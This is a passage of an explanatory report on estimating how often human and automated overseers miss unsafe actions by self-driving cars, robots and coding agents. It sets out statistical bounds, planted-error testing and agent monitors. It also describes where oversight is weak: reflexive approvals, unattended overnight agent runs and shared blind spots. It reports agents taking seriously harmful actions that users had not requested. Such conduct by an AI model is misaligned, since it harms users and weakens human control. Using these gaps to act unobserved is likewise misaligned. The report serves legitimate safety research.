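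NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. That window would include a crash like the one in Tempe, where the operator took control at the last instant. The reporting thresholds differ by type of system, which makes fleets hard to compare. For systems meant to do all the driving, such as robotaxis, a crash can be reportable for property damage alone. For systems that a driver must supervise constantly, the crash must involve a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

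NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, and does not adjust crash counts for either. A maker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more, while a maker without such data may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. First reports can be incomplete, and several reports can concern the same crash.

Crash counts can be incomplete even when cars have good data links. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office argued that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so Tesla's data may omit some of the worst cases. The letter is a critic's account, but Electrek reports that one of NHTSA's three simultaneous investigations into Tesla's supervised system concerns gaps in crash reporting. The others concern visibility and traffic violations.

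### How often people approve a coding agent's requests

Some companies that sell software agents can count how often users approve an agent's actions, as well as accidents. Anthropic, an AI company, sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, the agent traditionally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's undated *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent in August.

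Neither figure is a miss rate, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Let b be the share of requests that are dangerous and r the share that users reject. Even if every rejection stopped a dangerous request,

m ≥ 1 − r/b

whenever b is larger than r. With r at 3 per cent, users must have missed at least 70 per cent of dangerous requests if one request in ten was dangerous. If only one in 100 was dangerous, the 3 per cent that users rejected could include all of the dangerous requests or none of them, so m could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

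The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 per cent is equally ambiguous. Users may have become careless, or the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved rejection. Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex, and points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. But users may have rejected some of those plans as a matter of taste, not because they were dangerous. In a separate test, people caught 143 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, which is better evidence for Anthropic's suspicion than the approval rate is.

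A more direct sign that users miss harmful actions comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, and in 2.4 per cent of those where an automatic classifier checked them. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of dangerous requests, and they omit the requests that users refused. Another AI model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to use, perhaps for different kinds of work. Anthropic published the comparison to justify making the classifier the default.

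Willison, a programmer who commented on the announcement, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour.

### When nobody approves each step

Many users have stopped approving individual actions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. If a quarter of all dangerous actions occurred in such sessions and nobody interrupted those actions, m would be at least 25 per cent, even if users caught every dangerous request they saw.

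According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users let the agent run without approvals more often as they gain experience, from roughly 20 per cent of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns, where a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong.

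The reasons for interrupting the agent do not show that people were catching unsafe actions. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. A driver's takeover may likewise be a false alarm. Anthropic also relied on its own model to sort the reasons for interrupting.

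Human supervision seems to be less common on harder tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It cannot see all the checks its customers carry out, so the true shares may be higher.

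The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Some teams leave agents alone for much longer. Anthropic reports that at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, research agents work overnight and engineers review the finished changes in the morning. This review can keep faulty code out of a product, but it comes too late to prevent actions the agent took overnight, such as deleting a file or sending data elsewhere.

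HACO's behaviour policy assumes that a person judges every action before the agent carries it out. When nobody is watching, every unsafe action goes uncaught until someone discovers the problem, so the length of the delay matters more than how alert a person is at any given step. For example, an agent that acts once a minute takes about 10,000 actions in a week without checks.

### What the records leave out

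Field records show that trained people miss dangers, sometimes after choosing to look elsewhere. The records also include conditions that plausibly make misses more likely, such as working alone, a system that rarely fails, or software that gives no warning when it is having trouble. They do not show how much each condition matters, because investigators mostly examine cases that ended badly.

The operator in Tempe had travelled her route dozens of times, but the NTSB analysed her glances only on the fatal trip, so its analysis can't show whether her behaviour that night was typical. Uber's fleet had covered the same route about 50,000 times, usually with cameras on board, and a random sample of the recordings could have shown how often operators looked away. To calculate a miss probability from that rate, Uber would also have needed to know how often its software was about to do something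 unsafe, including the times an operator stopped it.

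## How the two error rates can be measured and bounded

The safety theorems take ε and κ as given, and the training experiments didn't measure either one separately. A team that wants to use the theorems has to estimate both rates for its own overseer. For each rate, it needs an upper limit that the true value is unlikely to exceed, because even a mediocre overseer can make few errors over a short period by chance.

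### What a clean record can show

Suppose an overseer faces n unsafe actions and stops all of them. If the conditional miss probability is m and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − m)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If m were above the limit, a perfect record would occur less than one time in 20. To show that m is below 0.001, the overseer must stop about 3,000 unsafe actions without a miss.

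If the overseer misses one, the calculation adds the chance of exactly one miss:

(1 − m)^n + n × m × (1 − m)^(n−1) = 0.05, so m ≈ 4.7/n

| Misses in n unsafe actions | 95% upper limit on m | Unsafe actions needed to show m below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

A lower confidence level requires fewer cases. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) use the same formulas for self-driving cars and note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components. At that level, about 700 clean cases would be enough, but an overseer whose m was exactly 0.001 would have an even chance of passing.

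The same limits apply to ε if n is the number of steps the human drives after taking over. In the HAIM-DRL experiments, Huang and colleagues allowed the expert at most one failure, and the human drove an average of 7,759 steps per run. If the steps are independent, one failure in 7,759 gives an upper limit on ε of about 0.0006, nearly five times the simple estimate of 1/7,759.

Even this limit is optimistic, because the steps within one takeover are not independent. If the 7,759 steps came from, say, 250 takeovers of about three seconds each, counting each takeover as one trial would be safer. One failure in 250 would then give a limit of 1.9 per cent per takeover.

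A team can also meet a requirement by discarding runs, so meeting it does not measure the error rate. With a true ε of 0.0005, the human would cause about four failures per run on average, and only one run in ten would have fewer than two. The formula is valid only if the team fixes the number of trials in advance and reports every result. The rule also covers only the human's own actions, so it puts no limit on κ.

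A clean record supports predictions only over a period shorter than the record. After n steps without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n per step, so the next n steps could bring three failures on average. To show that a 30,000-step training run will have at most one expected failure, a team needs three clean runs. To show at most one expected failure in 100 runs, it needs 300 clean runs, or 250 hours of supervision at HACO's pace. HACO's own failure rate is much easier to estimate precisely, but only because its failures were common. Its three runs contained about 90 violations in 90,000 steps, which puts the average rate at no more than about 0.0012 per step.

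### Waiting for rare errors

Kalra and Paddock calculated how long it would take to test self-driving cars by waiting for failures to occur naturally. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

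That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years with the same fleet. Minor failures, such as crashes and injuries, are more practical to measure because a few million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock conclude that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars become safer.

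Test cases for overseers are also slow to collect. An agent that takes ten steps a second and proposes an unsafe action once in 10,000 steps supplies 3.6 test cases an hour. Collecting 3,000 of them takes 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. If the agent proposes only one unsafe action per eight-hour day, collecting them takes 3,000 working days. Both the agent and the overseer would change in that time, so the result would no longer describe either of them.

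Natural cases also need sorting, because a takeover counts as a catch only if the agent's action was really unsafe. Kalra and Paddock mention that developers of self-driving cars reconstruct what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses similar replays to score AI models that supervise other software agents. Across 87 runs, the top two supervisors prevented a net 29.1 and 27.5 points of damage, a difference too small to show which was better. Only three of the ten possible pairs of supervisors differed significantly.

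One supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, raised false alarms in 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, a rate of 32 per cent with binomial confidence limits of about 15 and 54 per cent. Replay gives a fair comparison for each run, but with so few runs the rate remains uncertain. Replay also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy for software but requires a good simulator for cars.

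Unsafe software actions are harder to count than collisions because people often disagree about which actions were unsafe. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An estimate of m from such labels therefore partly measures whether the overseer agrees with the labeller.

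### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security can measure screeners' errors without waiting for real threats by planting fake ones. *Covert Testing*, a page by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which has a library of tens of thousands of pictures of bombs and bomb parts and inserts them at random into X-ray images of real carry-on bags. Since the TSA knows which bags contain a planted image, it can count how many screeners catch and how many they miss.

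The TSA also uses the system to train staff and keep them alert. Officers who find less than a secret target share of the planted images in a month must take extra training, according to *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies.

A team training a driving agent could do something similar in a simulator. At random moments, the program would replace the agent's action with a faulty one and record whether the overseer took over. With one planted error every ten minutes, 3,000 tests would take 500 hours. A more practical 300 tests would take 50 hours, and if the overseer caught every error, m would be below 1 per cent.

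The limit applies only to errors like the planted ones. Suppose the test library covers half of an agent's natural errors, and the overseer misses 0.1 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. The test would give an m of 0.1 per cent when the true figure is about 10 per cent. A larger library of familiar errors wouldn't reveal this. Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones, for example if the fault appears without the gradual build-up that usually warns a driver.

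Planting errors also changes how often the overseer sees errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so an overseer who meets six planted errors an hour will probably be more alert than one who meets a natural error once a week. If the team stops planting errors after the test, m may rise above the measured limit. Continued planting preserves the test conditions but uses some of the overseer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who gets tired when they have to judge every routine action, and safety in the model is highest when the system refers only some actions to that person. The model relies on assumptions about how people tire, so it can't show how many planted errors would be too many.

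The way people run a test can also distort its results. In another TSA programme, local role players tried to carry knives, guns and imitation explosives through checkpoints. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and according to Grover, officers did worse than they had with the local role players. Officers may have recognized the local role players, but the TSA was still looking for the cause when she testified. GAO's *Aviation Security* reported in 2019 that the TSA was moving these tests to a separate inspection office to make the data more valid.

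Good tests are of little use if the results aren't collected. Grover reported that nearly 14 per cent of airports submitted no data on projected images in fiscal year 2013. Some had new X-ray machines with the projection system switched off, and others had old machines that needed someone to upload the results by hand. The TSA also hadn't analysed the national data for trends. An average over the airports that did report could be too high or too low, depending on why the others didn't.

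### Lapses that come together

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, but misses can cluster. At ten steps per second, an overseer who looks at a phone for 26 seconds, as the operator in Tempe once did, would miss every error in 260 consecutive steps. Ten errors planted within a minute when the overseer is paying attention provide little more evidence than one, because the overseer was likely to catch all of them or none.

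Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by

1 + (b − 1) × r

where b is the number of tests in each cluster and r is the correlation between their results. If 3,000 tests come in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 545 independent tests, and a perfect record limits m to 0.55 per cent instead of 0.1. But a perfect record gives no information about r, since there are no misses to show whether they cluster. The safest design spreads the tests over many sessions, at different hours, with only a few in each.

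Spreading the tests out gives a better estimate of the average, but the theorems require a limit that holds in every state. If one kind of junction makes up 1 per cent of the tests, m could be 10 per cent at those junctions even when it is 0.1 per cent overall.

Testing each kind of situation separately takes many more tests. Suppose a team divides its 3,000 tests equally among 100 kinds and the overseer passes them all. With 30 tests of each kind, the upper limit on the error rate for any one kind is about 10 per cent. For the team to be 95 per cent confident about all 100 at once, the limit rises to about 22 per cent. Getting every kind below 0.1 per cent would take about 7,600 clean tests of each, or 760,000 in total. Even then, each limit would apply to an average over the junctions, speeds and weather that the team had grouped together. A measured rate therefore fits much better into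 the version of the bound that uses averages over the states the car visits, provided the tests occur in the same proportions as the real errors.

An average error rate also doesn't show how much experts differ. Huang and colleagues write that experts may take over at different moments and act differently afterwards, and that training stays safe if each of them satisfies both assumptions. Each expert therefore needs to be tested separately. If ten overseers pass 300 tests each, their average m is below 0.1 per cent, but the upper bound on any one overseer's m is still 1 per cent.

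Asking overseers how well they are doing can't replace measuring their error rates. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised software agents on several tasks. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. Many ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault, so a log of how much they did would also have been misleading.

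Calculating κ from m also requires the unsafe-proposal rate, p. Since p and m can rise together, as in the earlier example of poor visibility, the team has to multiply them within each kind of situation and then average the products, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

### Error probabilities from a handbook

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have faced a similar shortage of data for decades, because operators seldom make serious mistakes. They use human reliability analysis to estimate the chance of an error from the features of a task. In the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, an analyst breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch. The analyst then looks up a basic error probability for each step, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and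 combines the steps in a tree of possible outcomes. Many of the handbook's figures rest partly on expert judgement.

SPAR-H, a simpler method from 2005, starts with a probability of 0.01 for failing to diagnose a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action wrongly. The analyst multiplies both by factors for eight conditions, including available time, stress, training and fatigue. An overseer facing a sudden hazard would have barely enough time, which multiplies both probabilities by 10, and would probably be under high stress, which doubles them. The probability of error is then 0.2 for diagnosis and 0.02 for action, or about 0.22 in total.

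In Victor and colleagues' track experiment, 28 per cent of drivers crashed, which is close to the SPAR-H total. But in the SPAR-H estimate nearly all the risk comes from diagnosis, while on the track 13 per cent of drivers never took over and 17 per cent of those who did take over still crashed. The SPAR-H total also depends heavily on the analyst's judgement, falling to 0.11 if the analyst calls the stress normal and rising to 0.55 if the analyst calls it extreme. An analyst who already knows the crash rate can easily choose factors that fit it.

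The best-known check against data is a 1997 study by Kirwan and colleagues. Thirty British practitioners used THERP or one of two other methods to estimate error probabilities for which the researchers had real figures. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. Later studies compared predictions with the performance of reactor crews in simulators and found that analysts using the same method could reach quite different estimates.

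An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is often good enough to decide which part of a plant to improve first, but it is too coarse for the safety theorems. If an analyst puts the failure rate at 0.001 per step and is right to within a factor of ten, a run of 30,000 steps could have anywhere from 3 to 300 expected failures. The methods were also designed for control rooms, where operators follow written procedures and often have minutes to respond. Before a team has any data of its own, the methods can help it decide whether to shorten shifts or improve a warning display, but the limits on ε and κ have to come from tests.

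### Adding a second overseer

If one person misses 10 per cent of unsafe actions, a second who is equally good might seem to reduce the misses to 1 per cent. That is correct if their misses are independent. Suppose instead that both are blind to the same 5 per cent of cases, perhaps because a pillar blocks the view from both seats. Each of them then misses 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases, to make up the 10 per cent. The chance that both miss is

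0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The second person has cut the misses roughly in half, not by a factor of ten. A third with the same blind spot would reduce them only to 5.0 per cent.

THERP has formulas for this problem. The analyst judges how strongly two people's errors depend on each other and raises the second person's error probability accordingly. The table applies the formulas to two overseers who each miss 10 per cent.

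| Dependence between the overseers | Chance the second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low (THERP) | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate (THERP) | 23% | 2.3% |
| Shared blind spot of 5% | 53% | 5.3% |
| High (THERP) | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

A small shared blind spot has about the same effect as what THERP calls high dependence. Testing the overseers separately wouldn't reveal the blind spot, because each would have an m of 10 per cent in every row. The team has to give both overseers the same cases and count how often both miss. The usual limits then apply to the pair, so showing a joint miss probability below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 shared cases without a joint miss.

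Pairing a person with a program may reduce the dependence. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that when an AI system only advises or audits, its errors are largely unrelated to lapses in human attention. This is plausible for lapses, since a program doesn't get bored, but less so for hard cases, since conditions such as fog affect both cameras and eyes. The paper also warns that errors become correlated when people defer to the program. A person who trusts an automatic check may look less carefully, and would then have a higher m than in a test without the program.

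### A learned overseer with a human behind it

*UniIntervene++* combines these two layers for a robot arm that learns tasks such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A learned scheduler selects what controls the arm. It can leave the learning policy in control, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a programmed sequence of movements. A human watches and can override all three.

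With the system, the human controlled an average of 0.77 per cent of the training steps across five tasks, compared with 54 per cent under an earlier method in which an operator made the routine corrections. The trained robot succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 84 per cent under the earlier method. The longest task took about 131 minutes, and the human had control for roughly 24 seconds of that time. In towel folding, the human never took control.

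The paper reports no miss rate for the scheduler or the human, so it doesn't show how safe the combination is. As with the campus car's takeover rate, the human share could be low partly because the human missed some dangers. There were no takeovers in towel folding, so that task provides no evidence about the human's ε.

Several features of the design suggest that the two layers can't be treated as independent safeguards. The scheduler learns from the task reward minus a penalty for each use of assistance, not from a measure of danger. It chooses again only when the current controller finishes its turn, so until then only an external override can stop a dangerous movement. At regular intervals, the system forces the scheduler to leave the learning policy in control, to test how much it can do alone. Large deviations from the demonstrated path can end such a trial early, but otherwise the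 human is the only safeguard.

The scheduler also processes camera images with a frozen copy of the learning policy's vision network. If that network misses a cable on the table, the policy may hit the cable and the scheduler may not intervene. The human could still see the cable, but may not be paying attention after an hour with almost nothing to do.

Suppose the scheduler catches 90 per cent of unsafe actions, and the human alone would also catch 90 per cent. If the human catches only half of what the scheduler misses, because those cases are harder and rarer, the pair misses 5 per cent instead of the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Researchers could measure how often the human catches what the scheduler misses by planting faults that the scheduler is known to miss and recording how many the human stops.

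### Rules for when an agent may act alone

Some researchers set a threshold for when an agent has to stop or ask, and prove a limit on the resulting errors, instead of estimating how reliable a person is. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents that work through hundreds of steps, using a program that monitors each run and stops the ones that seem bound to fail.

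At every step, a monitor checks a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a tool has failed or the agent has repeated an action. A search over past runs finds a combination of conditions that holds often in failed runs and less often in successful ones. The program then keeps a score, which starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by

e^(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ)

X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, p₀ is a reference rate of firing, and λ sets how strongly each step counts. The program stops the run when the score reaches 1/α. If the monitor fires with probability p₀ at each step, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

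In the experiment, p₀ was 0.78, λ about 0.33 and α 0.01. Each step multiplies the score by about 1.07 if the monitor fires and 0.77 if it doesn't. The monitor has to fire 73 times in a row to take the score from 1 to 100, and one step without a firing cancels about four firings.

Chen and colleagues trained the monitor on 180 attempts by a coding agent to fix software bugs and tested it on 120 others. It stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. Stopping these runs reduced computation, measured in text processed, by about a third. As an overseer, the monitor would have an m of 70 per cent. Because the test included only 22 runs that would have succeeded, the true rate of false stops could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent.

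The guarantee covers future runs under two conditions. First, successful runs, past and future, must be interchangeable with one another, meaning that their order carries no information, and so must failed runs. The runs don't have to be independent. Second, the learned monitor must be stable, meaning that leaving out one training run seldom changes its behaviour much. Chen and colleagues had the proofs checked by computer, which would have caught an error like the ε² in HACO's theorem.

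The limit is loose because the training set contained only 34 successful runs. Even with a perfectly stable monitor, the paper's simplified formula gives a limit on false stops of about 36 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, before adding the term for the score.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assesses single actions instead of whole runs. It estimates the chance that an action is wrong and multiplies it by how much harm would follow. A search that is probably wrong can go ahead, while a bank transfer with the same chance of error gets more scrutiny. Depending on the expected harm and whether the action can be undone, the system carries it out directly, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), or asks a person to approve it.

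The system may carry out actions directly if their estimated risk is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, Zhang and colleagues take n past actions that would have passed it, calculate their average harm, and require that

average harm + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) ≤ the permitted harm

K is the number of thresholds tried, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. The square root is a safety margin for chance variation. With 40,000 recorded actions, K = 20 and δ = 0.1, the margin was about 0.010. The rule therefore couldn't certify any limit below 0.014, even though the true average harm was about 0.004. The margin is this wide because the inequality behind it doesn't account for harm being rare.

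This guarantee needs independent records from the same distribution as the actions in use. Actions within one run influence each other, so Zhang and colleagues kept only one action from each run, and 40,000 records required 40,000 runs. The guarantee also covers only the average over all directly executed actions, so a small group of them can be far more dangerous than the average. Zhang and colleagues also tried to limit the total risk of each run by adding up the estimated risks and stopping direct execution when the sum reached a limit. But the true risk was higher than the estimate on 54 per cent of the directly executed steps, and in one setting the harm exceeded the limit by 10 per cent.

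Zhang and colleagues' results come from a simulation that explicitly assumes human approval removes 96 per cent of errors. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people caught about 14 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every form of scrutiny, the share of runs with a serious harmful effect rose from 7 to 21 per cent. The system can decide which actions a person should see, but how much harm this prevents depends on that person's m.

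Both methods also assume that future runs resemble past ones, which is reasonable for a finished agent doing steady work. An agent in training changes with every update, so old records of its behavior gradually become less accurate. A team would have to collect new records after each substantial change, which could mean tens of thousands of new runs for *CASEL*'s threshold.
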